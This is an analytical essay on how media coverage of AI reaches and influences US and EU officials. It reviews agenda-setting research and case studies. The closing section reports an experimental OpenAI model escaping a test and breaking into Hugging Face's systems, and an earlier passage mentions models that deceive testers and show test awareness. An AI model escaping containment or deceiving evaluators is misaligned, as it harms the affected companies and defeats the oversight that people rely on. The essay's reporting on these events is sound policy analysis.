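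An aide can also ask a chatbot for the day's AI news, and the chatbot then selects stories as an aggregator would. Unlike Techmeme, where readers can see the stories lower down the page, a chatbot doesn't show the stories it left out. IPPR's *AI's got news for you* describes AI companies as making "invisible editorial choices".

IPPR, a British think tank, tested how ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews answered questions about the news. IPPR's *Revealed* reports that ChatGPT used *The Guardian* as a source in 58 per cent of its answers and *The Telegraph* in 4 per cent. The BBC, Britain's most popular news outlet, did not appear in ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that, on average, 34 per cent of each tool's citations of journalism went to a single news brand. Licensing deals and blocked access explain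 some of these results, and IPPR (2026) warns that the sources can change overnight. Two aides who ask the same question a month apart could get answers based on different newspapers.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that ordinary search engines also favoured a small number of popular outlets. But a search engine returns a page of links, so an aide who dislikes the first result can open another.

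Data from public relations companies suggest a different pattern, in which chatbots favour specialist reporters over famous outlets (Pachal, 2026, *AI is changing which journalists matter to PR*). Muck Rack, which sells software to publicists, compared the journalists publicists pitch most often with those AI tools cite most often and found a 2 per cent overlap. Journalism of any kind made up 20 to 30 per cent of the links the AI tools cited.

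IPPR's results come from British questions about the news, while publicists care about questions on any subject that affects a client, so the two sets of results may be compatible. If so, a general request for AI news would lead an aide to a few large outlets, while a detailed question about a system card might lead to a specialist newsletter that nobody in the office reads. That would help alignment stories reach an office, but only if its staff already knew enough to ask. None of this research used questions from congressional staff.

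Condensing a story can also introduce errors. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants about the news for a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. DW, one of the broadcasters, reports that 45 per cent had at least one significant problem, 31 per cent had serious problems with sources and 20 per cent had major factual errors. Among answers about BBC content, the share with significant problems had fallen from 51 per cent in an earlier study to 37 per cent. The 2025 study tested free consumer versions, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, and much better models have come out since, so these rates probably overstate the errors an aide would meet now.

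Omissions will be harder to fix than factual errors. A chatbot's summary of the Mythos 5.2 launch could leave out test awareness, as Android Authority's story did, and still contain no false sentence for an aide to catch.

Congress is also regulating the companies whose chatbots its staff use. That is a conflict of interest, although none of the people the *Post* quotes describes a chatbot slanting an answer in its maker's favour. Researchers could test for such a slant by asking chatbots from several companies the same questions about pending AI bills and comparing the answers.

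### David Sacks and other advisers with a microphone

Some people reach officials both through the media and in person. David Sacks, one of the four hosts of *All-In*, was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency for about fourteen months. Trump appointed him in December 2024, and he started work around 20 January 2025, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2025). As a special government employee, he could work no more than 130 days in twelve months, or about two and a half days a week. Craft Ventures, the investment firm where he was a co-founder and partner, said he was splitting each week between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit.

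Bose reported for Reuters on 26 March 2026 that Sacks was leaving the post and would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The White House had announced the council's first members the day before in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). Sacks was still co-chair in September. Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* that the informal title of "AI czar" passed in October to Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton leads a new Super Intelligence Force with three other officials. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no budget or statutory authority.

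The best evidence of Sacks's influence after he left his White House job is advice he gave Trump on reviewing AI models. In May 2026, concern about Anthropic's Mythos model led the White House to consider overseeing the most advanced models before their release. Basu reports that Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders warned that it could slow American companies while China raced ahead. Because several people made that argument, it is unclear how much difference Sacks alone made. Still, the advice concerned a particular plan that then changed, and there is no comparable evidence of influence for any episode of *All-In*.

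Someone who reaches officials both in person and through the media can make one opinion look like several. A White House aide might hear Sacks play down a risk in a meeting and again on *All-In*, then read his statement that fear of AI is "becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

Marc Andreessen, whose firm produces *The a16z Show*, also sits on the council, alongside *All-In* hosts Sacks and David Friedberg. A third *All-In* host, Chamath Palihapitiya, was rumoured to be a candidate for AI czar before Trump chose Clayton.

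### Researchers, fellows and lobbyists

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) gives members of Congress and their staff nonpartisan analysis and keeps their requests confidential. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration in June 2026 that accuracy and speed can conflict. If an office wants a fully cited memo by a deadline CRS can't meet, CRS may call and ask what the member most urgently needs to know. A chatbot will produce the whole memo immediately, which is a strong temptation for an aide who is short of time. CRS tested six language models on summarizing bills and found none good enough, and Donfried advised offices to "go to CRS first".

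Until the 1990s Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, it produced about 750 reports in 23 years, at the request of committee leaders and under a politically balanced board of legislators. Some were in-depth studies that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Such an office suits slow risks because its researchers do not need a new event to justify returning to a subject. Congress abolished the office during a push for smaller government. A science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, has taken on part of the work and grown from 49 to more than 100 staff. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the team "better than nothing".

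Fellowships supply some of the missing expertise. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. A fellow who can read a system card doesn't need a reporter to identify the important parts. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains mid-career conservative staff and helps run a network that takes more senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Critics say such programmes too often have links to the technology industry.

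Companies offer officials their knowledge for free. Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. The total is slightly more than the Office of Technology Assessment's final annual budget, about $45 million in today's money, although Google and Meta lobby on much besides AI. Company briefings can be accurate and still cover only the topics the company chooses, as in a press release. Samuel Hammond, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts and a commercial interest in the rules for selling chips.

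The executive branch can summon AI companies. On 3 December 2026, members of the White House's AI task force met six of them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to announce a process for monitoring their models' alignment. Officials could discuss alignment with the companies directly, without relying on news coverage, though months of coverage may have helped make such a meeting politically worthwhile. The government also has a technical centre in the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports concerns about its independence because its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office.

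Most of these sources are better at explaining a subject than at putting it on the agenda. CRS, for instance, usually helps after an office has decided what to ask. Hammond says aides come to him with little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI". By then something has caught the boss's attention, perhaps a headline, a constituent or a donor. Lobbyists are the main exception, since their clients pay them to raise subjects as well as explain them.

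### Offices with little expertise

There is no public count of offices that have someone who understands AI. Every congressional office can call the Congressional Research Service (CRS), so offices differ mostly in staff, time and access. Committees that write AI bills can build up a staff of specialists. A House member who sits on none of those committees and has no technical fellow may rely on a generalist who covers AI and several other subjects. Such an office seems more likely to get its idea of the main risk from the week's news, especially when a reporter or constituent wants an answer the same day.

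The gap is probably widest in state legislatures. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, according to Transformer. South Dakota's legislators have no full-time staff, and Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator there, told the *Post* that she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research, speeches and writing legislation. A field experiment has tested what engages state legislators with AI policy, so there is better evidence about how they respond to information than about where they usually get it.

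Some national legislatures have more help than Congress. Germany kept its equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment, and its parliament had a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's release. Members could consult it when alarming stories appeared. Members of Congress had to request an analysis, ask a company or read the news coverage.

Hulse's example suggests that an office without experts may rely on a chatbot, or on a lobbyist who offers to explain a bill, rather than on headlines. Transformer argues that company briefings fill the gap in expertise in Congress, which would make the least expert offices depend more on industry than on the press. A researcher could test this by comparing offices before and after a technical fellow arrives. If the offices had been following the news, their questions and bills should then track the week's AI stories less closely. If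 they had been following lobbyists, their wording should match the companies' proposals less closely.

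## Evidence that coverage changes what officials attend to

To show that coverage influences officials, researchers need a comparison in which the coverage differs and little else does. Comparing offices before and after a technical fellow arrives would not prove that the news had influenced them, because an office that takes on a fellow may be changing in other ways too. Researchers have studied this question since the mid-1970s. *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda* counts only eighteen empirical studies of the media's effect on politicians' priorities up to the mid-2000s, and more than thirty between 2005 and 2015. Some of the best evidence comes from subjects unrelated to AI, such as disaster relief.

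### A television investigation

In *Media and agenda setting* (1983), Cook, Tyler and colleagues built an experiment around one television investigation into fraud in home health care. They questioned policymakers before and after the broadcast, and also studied the public and interest group leaders. The results suggested that the programme changed how important the public and policymakers thought the issue was.

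Policy later changed too, but Cook and colleagues attributed this to journalists and government staff working together, not to the shift in public opinion. Such collaboration can make the order of events misleading. Suppose a reporter investigating voice-cloning fraud shares the findings with a committee's staff before the broadcast, and the staff schedule a hearing for a few days after it. The reporter influenced the committee as a source for its staff, but a researcher who compared the dates of stories and hearings would mistake the hearing for a response to the coverage.

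### Stories with a random publication date

In *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) randomized when news outlets published stories, to separate the effect of the stories from the effect of the events behind them. They recruited 48 mostly small outlets, including *The Nation*, *Ms. Magazine* and *The Chicago Reporter*. For each experiment, two to five of the outlets wrote articles on an agreed subject within one of 11 broad policy areas. The researchers then flipped a coin to decide in which of two consecutive weeks the outlets would publish. In the other week, the outlets tried not to publish more than usual on the subject.

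King and colleagues avoided weeks when they expected relevant news. They would not have tested immigration articles, for example, if the president was due to speak about immigration in either week. Surprises could still happen, but the coin flip made them equally likely to fall in either week. A story can start a conversation across the whole country, so the researchers could not divide Americans into exposed and unexposed groups. Each experiment therefore counted as a single observation, even though it might affect millions of people, which made the design expensive.

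King and colleagues report that publication increased discussion of the policy area on Twitter (now X) by 13,166 posts over the week, or about 62.7 per cent of a normal day's volume. A normal day therefore had about 21,000 posts, and the average daily increase over the six days they tracked was closer to 10 per cent. The estimate is imprecise. The researchers kept running experiments until the result reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they note that a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to twice the estimate, with values near the middle much more likely than those at the ends.

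This is strong evidence that even small outlets can change what people discuss, but the researchers did not measure how officials responded. The experiments also took place in quiet weeks, whereas AI stories often appear in the same week as a launch or a breach, which could increase interest in them or draw attention away from them. Page views of the articles were 95.7 per cent lower on the sixth day than on the first, so an office that noticed stories only when the public reacted would have had a few days to notice them.

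### Whether legislators follow or lead

Coverage could reach legislators through the public if legislators respond to what people are discussing. In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) compared about 650,000 Twitter posts by members of Congress from 2013 and 2014 with posts by 36 large media outlets and four samples of users: a random sample, an "attentive" sample who followed major news outlets, and supporters of each party. The researchers used software to sort the posts into topics and drew 46 political issues from them. These included gun violence, Ebola and government surveillance, but none was about AI.

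The researchers then predicted each group's attention to an issue from all the groups' attention to it over the previous seven days. The table shows how much legislators' attention rose, added up over 15 days, after a one-time increase of 10 percentage points in another group's attention.

| Group whose attention rose | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Their own party's supporters | about 3 points | about 3 points |
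| The other party's supporters | 2.5 points | 2 points |
| Attentive public | 2.25 points | about 1.75 points |
| General public | 2 points | 1.5 points |

Effects in the other direction were smaller. Republican supporters' attention rose by only 0.75 points after the same increase among Democrats in Congress, and by only 1.25 points after the same increase among Republicans in Congress. Barberá and colleagues conclude that legislators follow public discussion more than they lead it, and follow their own supporters most. The media's attention also predicted Congress's later attention better than Congress's predicted the media's, which is the opposite of what indexing would suggest.

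They also say that politicians rarely follow the general public, but this seems too strong, since politicians' responses to the public were at least half as large as their responses to party supporters. Their better argument is that most people pay so little attention to politics that a 10-point rise in attention among the general public is unlikely. If the pattern holds for AI, a risk will reach a legislator's agenda faster when it worries the party's supporters than when it mildly worries everyone.

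Posts don't always show when a legislator began paying attention to an issue. A senator may work on a bill for a month, brief a reporter about it, and post about it only after the story appears. It would then seem that the news had prompted the senator's interest. Barberá and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out unobserved causes of this kind. They also used software to identify topics from legislators' own posts, so they could have missed subjects that worried the public but that Congress ignored. The results were similar when they identified topics from everyone's posts instead.

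### Why the findings differ

Some researchers have found that the media strongly influence politicians' agendas, and others have found no influence. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006) reviewed these results in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* and proposed that the influence depends on the type of issue, the country, the period, and which media and political agendas a researcher compares. *One concept, many interpretations* summarizes their explanation for the disagreement, which is that the studies have different designs.

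Whether AI coverage appears to influence officials depends a great deal on which political agenda a study measures. Researchers often distinguish symbolic agendas, such as speeches and parliamentary questions, from substantial ones, such as laws and budgets. A senator can post about a researcher's resignation within minutes and without spending any money, while funding for a testing institute has to come from somewhere else in the budget. Someone who studies posts is therefore more likely to find that coverage matters than someone who studies budgets, and both findings could be correct.

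Van Aelst (2014), in *Media, Political Agendas and Public Policy*, adds that agenda-setting research reveals little about how issues are framed. For example, a hearing on beating China in AI and a hearing on models that deceive their testers would each count as one AI hearing. Coverage could move a committee from the first subject to the second without changing the number of hearings.

### Competition for attention

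In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. American television networks, which had covered the Columbine shooting a month earlier, reported extensively on the Atlanta shooting and ignored the storm. The storm's victims received no relief from the US government. About a year before, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. Two days after that coverage, the US ambassador declared the storm a disaster, and its victims received American aid.

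In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) tested whether this was part of a pattern by studying 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The evening news covered about 10 per cent of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief to 19 per cent.

Comparing the disasters that the networks covered with those they ignored would exaggerate the effect of news. Worse disasters attract both reporters and aid, and officials who already plan to send aid may alert the press. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used instruments, which is the economists' term for things that change the amount of coverage but are otherwise unconnected to the decision. One was the Olympic Games, which take up time on the news but do not affect how deadly a flood in Bangladesh is. If victims are less likely to get relief during the Games,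 the most plausible reason is the loss of coverage.

A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news than one at another time, and about 6 points less likely to receive relief. It had to kill about three times as many people to have the same chance of relief.

The second instrument was the number of minutes that broadcasts spent on their top three items, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. When that number rose by 2.4 minutes, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. The effect of coverage is then

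effect of coverage on relief = fall in chance of relief / fall in chance of coverage

or 3/4. In other words, coverage raised the chance of relief by about 75 points for the disasters that lost their place on the news because other stories took it. The same calculation with the Olympics alone gives 110 points, which is impossible for a probability and shows how imprecise the method is. With both instruments and adjustments for the severity of each disaster, the estimate is 68 points, with a standard error of 25.

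These large figures apply only to borderline disasters, which editors cover on a quiet day and drop on a busy one. Coverage did not affect relief for the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, which was certain to get it, or for the many small disasters that had no chance of it. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect is unlikely to exceed 16 points.

The method fails if the Olympics affect relief in another way, such as by distracting the officials who decide on it. Eisensee and Strömberg excluded the Games that had created political problems (1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984) and found the same drop in relief. Baseball's World Series, which has little to do with government, had effects of similar size, but they were not statistically significant. For the second instrument, the researchers excluded the third of each year's disasters that coincided with the most other news,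 and the estimated effect of coverage hardly changed.

These checks also clarify that the study measures competition for time on the news. Stories that lost out on airtime were less likely to lead to official action. Issues also compete for officials' own time, as when a committee has room for only one hearing, but Eisensee and Strömberg had to rule that out as an explanation to make their case.

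The networks covered around 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5 per cent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages, which develop more slowly. After adjusting for differences such as the country and the number of people affected, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage would have to kill 38,920 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic disaster that killed one. Their estimate shows how strongly the frequency effect that Galtung and Ruge described can reduce coverage of a slow problem.

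Some disasters with little coverage still received help. The office gave relief in 30 per cent of droughts, 27 per cent of volcanic disasters and 68 per cent of infestations, such as plagues of locusts. Droughts were far deadlier on average, and officials had a programme for responding to disasters and some figures on the people affected. A slow AI risk could get attention in the same way if an agency were responsible for it and had something to count. Employment statistics provide figures on job losses, but there are none like them for alignment risk, so official attention to it probably depends more on the news.

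An alignment finding in a system card may well be a borderline story, one an editor might run on a slow news day but drop when a war begins or a rival releases a model. A breach like the one at Hugging Face is more like the 2004 earthquake, because officials would have heard about it whatever else was happening that week.

Researchers could use the same method to study AI by comparing how many letters and statements lawmakers issued about incidents that came to light on busy and quiet news days. Unlike the timing of an earthquake, however, the release of a system card is a company's choice, and the company could publish bad news on a busy day. Incidents discovered by outsiders would therefore make a fairer test.

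### Public attention to AI and posts by Congress

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether the public and the press lead Congress on AI. Schiff collected about 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff then used keywords to identify three frames, which presented AI as a source of economic innovation, an ethical problem or an international competition.

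One of Schiff's methods was vector autoregression, which Barberá and colleagues also used. It predicts several series at once from their own past and each other's:

yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

Here yₜ is a list of three numbers for week *t*: posts by the public, posts by Congress and articles in the *Times*. (Schiff used the change in each number since the previous week.) The list c holds constants, and eₜ holds whatever the model fails to predict. Each A is a grid of nine numbers that give the effect of each series on itself and on the other two after a certain delay. The letter *p* is the number of past weeks in the model, which was two in Schiff's. With only one past week, the line for Congress would be

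Congress(this week) = constant + *a* × Congress(last week) + *b* × public(last week) + *d* × *Times*(last week) + error

This extends the equation for two news outlets to three groups. The public "leads" Congress if *b* is clearly above zero. As with the outlets, that shows that the public's attention predicts Congress's, but not necessarily that it influences it.

Because the effects feed into one another, researchers usually report what follows from a single jump in one series. Suppose the public makes 10,000 more posts than normal in one week, and half of any such excess carries over to the next week. Suppose also that every 1,000 extra public posts lead to 0.1 extra posts by Congress a week later, and that a fifth of Congress's own excess carries over. Congress would then make 1.0 extra posts in the first week after the jump, 0.7 in the second and 0.39 in the third, or about two in total.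 (These numbers are invented.)

In Schiff's model, a jump in public posts predicted more posts by Congress, but not the reverse. *Times* articles also seemed to affect Congress, but the range of plausible effects included zero. Past public posts accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and past *Times* articles for 4 to 5 per cent.

Schiff's headline figures come from a different method, which compares two series in the same week after allowing for trends. The table shows how many more posts Congress made, relative to its weekly average, when another series was one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation) higher.

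| Posts by Congress about | Rise in public posts | Rise in *Times* articles |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | +22.4% | +13.1% |
| Innovation | +20.2% | +18.0% |
| Ethics | +13.1% (not significant) | +13.6% (not significant) |
| Competition | +3.7% (not significant) | +3.7% (not significant) |

(The percentages may be too high. Schiff gives Congress's average as 6.66 posts a week, but 1,477 posts over three years is about 9.5 a week. With that average, the first row would be about 16 and 9 per cent.)

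Comparisons within the same week cannot show whether Congress or the public moved first. Schiff argues that influence probably ran from the public to Congress, because a rise in Congress's posts went with only 2.4 per cent more posts by the public. But the small size of that increase is weak evidence of direction, since a correlation within a week is the same in both directions and Congress's handful of weekly posts naturally varies more, in percentage terms, than the public's 31,000. When Schiff left out the current week and tested only delays of one to three weeks, the effects were no longer significant. The data show fairly clearly that Congress and the public discussed AI in the same weeks, but they are much weaker evidence that the public led.

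Schiff's result for ethics is weak evidence that officials ignore ethical coverage. Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress when it discusses AI generally or as a source of innovation, but not when it discusses ethics. However, the estimated effect of *Times* articles about AI ethics was slightly larger than that of *Times* articles about AI in general. It was not statistically significant, partly because Congress members posted about ethics only 413 times in three years.

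Congress became much more interested in ethics over the period. The ethics frame grew from almost none of its AI posts to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8, so the people using #AI seem unlikely to have caused the change. In the *Times*, the share rose from about 70 per cent to more than 90. This is consistent with the press influencing Congress, but two trends can rise together without one causing the other. The *Times* figures also come from a loose measure, which counted any article containing a single keyword. By the same method, 69 per cent of the newspaper's AI articles contained the competition frame, a far higher share than CSET's narrower search found.

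The study provides little evidence about alignment, because Schiff's ethics frame combines safety with bias, inequality and human rights, and a separate "AI safety" frame became prominent only after 2019. Users of one hashtag are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, probably younger, better educated and more often male than Americans in general.

### Emails to state legislators

An experiment can test the effect of framing without establishing whether the media or officials acted first. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails described the think tank. Each email also stressed either technological competition or the ethical implications of AI. The researchers recorded who clicked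 links to further material and who registered for and attended a webinar.

Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent and stories increased it by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so the absolute changes could be small. If 5 per cent of offices had responded to the control emails, 6.4 per cent would have responded to expert information and 6.7 per cent to stories. With about 2,400 offices in each group, about seven more offices would have responded to stories than to expert information.

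The emails with an ethical frame worked as well as those with an economic one. This is another reason not to conclude from Schiff's time series that legislators are unresponsive to ethical concerns, especially since the experiment assigned the frames directly and did not depend on the public to raise them.

Offices in more professional legislatures engaged more with both stories and expert information, which suggests that engagement depends partly on having enough staff to read email. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy also engaged more with both, which fits the idea that offices new to the subject are easier to influence.

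Journalists favour stories with people and a sequence of events, but the offices in this experiment were almost as willing to engage with expert information as with stories. A gradual risk that produces few events may therefore lose more attention in the newsroom than it would if someone explained it directly to a legislator's staff. But the researchers sent emails, not news, and an office could click on a link out of curiosity and never return to the subject.

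### How far attention is from law

Much of this evidence stops well short of legislation, as the table shows.

| Study | Possible influence | What the researchers measured | Distance from a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | A television investigation | Views of an issue's importance, and later policy | Policy changed, but through journalists' work with staff |
| King and colleagues | Articles in small outlets | Twitter posts by Americans | Officials' reactions not studied |
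| Barberá and colleagues | Public and media attention | Legislators' posts | A post commits nobody to a vote |
| Eisensee and Strömberg | Television news | Decisions to give disaster relief | Official action under existing powers |
| Schiff | Public posts and *Times* articles | Legislators' posts about AI | A post commits nobody to a vote |
| Schiff and Schiff | Emails from a think tank | Clicks and webinar attendance | Staff looked for information |

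Disaster relief is the most consequential outcome for which there is good evidence that coverage was the cause, but granting relief is much easier than passing a law. For most of the period that Eisensee and Strömberg studied, a disaster declaration allowed the head of a US mission to commit up to $25,000 immediately, and further aid could follow. Congress did not have to draft or pass a bill. An AI regulator with existing powers might respond to the news similarly, for instance by opening an inquiry, but it would be a mistake to assume that Congress would.

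Posts are a reasonable measure of what legislators want to be seen discussing. Schiff cites research that found the issues they post about closely match those in their press releases. Members of Congress made roughly 1.1 million posts from 2017 to 2019, but only about one in 750 concerned AI, and more than half of the members who posted never mentioned it.

Wolfe and colleagues describe a model by Michelle Wolfe in which media attention influenced how quickly a bill became law but had no direct effect on the probability that it passed. They suggest treating coverage as an amplifier that helps officials decide which of many signals about a problem to take seriously. On that view, a story about a failed alignment test would have more effect on a committee that had already heard the same concern from an agency or an expert.

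Neither of the two AI studies measured hearings or bills. A researcher could do so by counting stories and hearings about each AI risk separately and fitting the same kind of model that Schiff used. A model that looked back only two weeks would miss much of any effect, because staff often plan hearings weeks ahead and spend months drafting bills.

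## Four cases of coverage and official response

Weekly counts of stories and posts can miss the effect of coverage on a hearing that takes two months to arrange. Following one story for longer shows what officials did about it, and their letters sometimes name the articles their staff had read. Three of the four stories led to inquiries, bills or a law, and the fourth apparently led to nothing. Each case covers what became public and when, how quickly officials responded, whether they cited the coverage, what they did, and whether their actions dealt with the risk.

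### Focusing events

A focusing event, such as the fall in share prices after DeepSeek's release, draws press and official attention at once. In the 1990s the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined the term more strictly. Under his definition, the event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible. The harm is concentrated on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn about the event at virtually the same time.

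It matters for research on the press whether officials learn of a problem before the public does. An agency that has known about a problem for months can choose when to announce it and have a policy ready. When a bridge collapses, officials find out at the same time as everyone else, often from the news, and reporters ask for their response before they have one.

Kingdon's interviews with Washington specialists suggested that newspapers mattered little. He also thought focusing events rarely put a subject on the agenda by themselves and were more likely to strengthen a concern that officials already had. He observed that specialists often have a solution ready and wait for a problem that will make others want it, so a bill that appears two days after a disaster was probably written before it.

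### Meta's rules for chatbots

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published an investigation by Jeff Horwitz into an internal Meta document setting rules for its chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025).

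The focusing event was the Reuters report of 14 August, which made Meta's rules public. The rules were already in force. On the same day, Reuters also reported the death of a cognitively impaired man who fell while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was real, so readers learned of a victim as well as the policy.

Senator Josh Hawley responded the next day. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to preserve the company's records and hand over documents so that Congress could investigate. The letter begins "Reports indicate", without naming the news agency. Senator Ed Markey named Reuters in a letter published by his office, and also cited a survey in which 72 per cent of teenagers had used AI companions. Markey had written to Meta about its chatbots in September 2023, almost two years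 before the investigation.

Regulators acted within a month. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general, citing the revelations about Meta, warned AI companies that they would use their powers to protect children. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. Hawley chaired a hearing on chatbots five days later, and in October he and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

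Reuters's influence is clearer in the first letters than in what came later. On 26 August the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and bereaved parents testified at Hawley's hearing. The FTC sent its orders to seven companies, only some of which were connected to Meta's rules. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots in October, but legislators had introduced the bill in January, seven months before Reuters's investigation.

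The quickest remedy came from Meta rather than from officials. The company confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, according to Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*. Meta had already withdrawn the worst rules when Hawley wrote, and he complained that it had done so only because they had come to light. The letters and the FTC's orders mainly obtained information, which could show whether Meta was enforcing its new rules. A reporter with a leaked document could not easily check this.

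A chatbot that flirted with a child under these rules was doing what its developer had decided to allow, so this was neither misuse nor a failure of alignment. A count limited to those two kinds of risk would leave out one of the quickest official responses to an AI story.

### Grok and the European ban

Around the start of January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and some children into sexualised images. Many of the images appeared publicly on X. Reporters publicized and investigated them, but officials could learn about them without a leak because anyone with an account could see them.

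Regulators that already had the power to act did so first. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. The European Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The EU also made a new law, which took longer.

| Date | Step in the EU | Ban on "nudification" |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes amendments to the AI Act | Not included |
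| January 2026 | Grok scandal | – |
| March 2026 | Parliament proposes its changes | Added |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and governments reach a deal | Included |
| 24 July 2026 | Final law published | Included |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban begins to apply | In effect |

The law was therefore planned before the scandal, but the plan did not include the ban. The European Commission had proposed the package, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, to simplify rules for businesses. Its *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) still described the package as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive. Members of Parliament wanted to "introduce a new ban", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. When Parliament gave its final approval, Michael McNamara, one of the two members in charge of the law, said he was proud that Parliament had "fought for the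 ban", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

Parliament had already listed AI nudity apps among the technologies needing action in a non-binding resolution on children's safety online. It passed the resolution on 26 November 2025, a week after the Commission's proposal and a month before the scandal. Some members would probably have pressed for a ban even without the scandal, but the resolution covered many other subjects and did not commit the EU to a ban within a year.

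A deadline also helped. The package had to become law before 2 August 2026 to postpone the first large group of rules for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply that day. It became law less than a week before the deadline. ComplexDiscovery (2026) calculates that the new schedule gave companies up to 16 extra months. Because the Commission and national governments wanted the delay, Parliament could attach its ban to a law that was already moving quickly. If the images had appeared in September, supporters of a ban might have had to wait for another amendment to the AI Act.

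Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes the May agreement as following "global outrage" over Grok. The ban's content supports that account more strongly than its timing alone. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers AI systems whose purpose is to create non-consensual intimate images or images of child abuse, as well as systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. A ban on purpose-built apps alone would not have covered Grok, which is a general chatbot.

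The ban addresses the risk directly, but a lot depends on what counts as a reasonable safety measure. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* dates the new provisions to 2 December, so it is too early to know how regulators and courts will interpret them. People in the January images had to rely on older laws.

It is also hard to tell how much of the outrage came from press coverage, because victims themselves posted about the images, politicians use X, and many people saw the images in their own feeds.

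### The Hugging Face breach

The public learned in two steps that an experimental OpenAI model had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced an intrusion and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

The day after the second announcement, the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) reported renewed calls for regulation. By 23 July lawmakers had proposed two bills, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). One, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let federal officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model. The other, from six House members of both parties, would have independent auditors examine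 the most powerful models.

Reporters had less success getting information from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. In much of its later correspondence, Congress requested information that OpenAI had not yet disclosed.

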